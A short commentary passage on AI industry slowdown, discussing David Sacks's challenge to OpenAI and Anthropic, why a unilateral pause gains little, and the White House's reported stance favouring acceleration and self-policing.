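David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted favourable regulation or votes. That is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that stopped alone would gain only a few months, so it could reasonably want the others to stop too.

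The companies can't arrange a slowdown without governments, and the White House showed little interest in helping. Trump met the industry's leaders there on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
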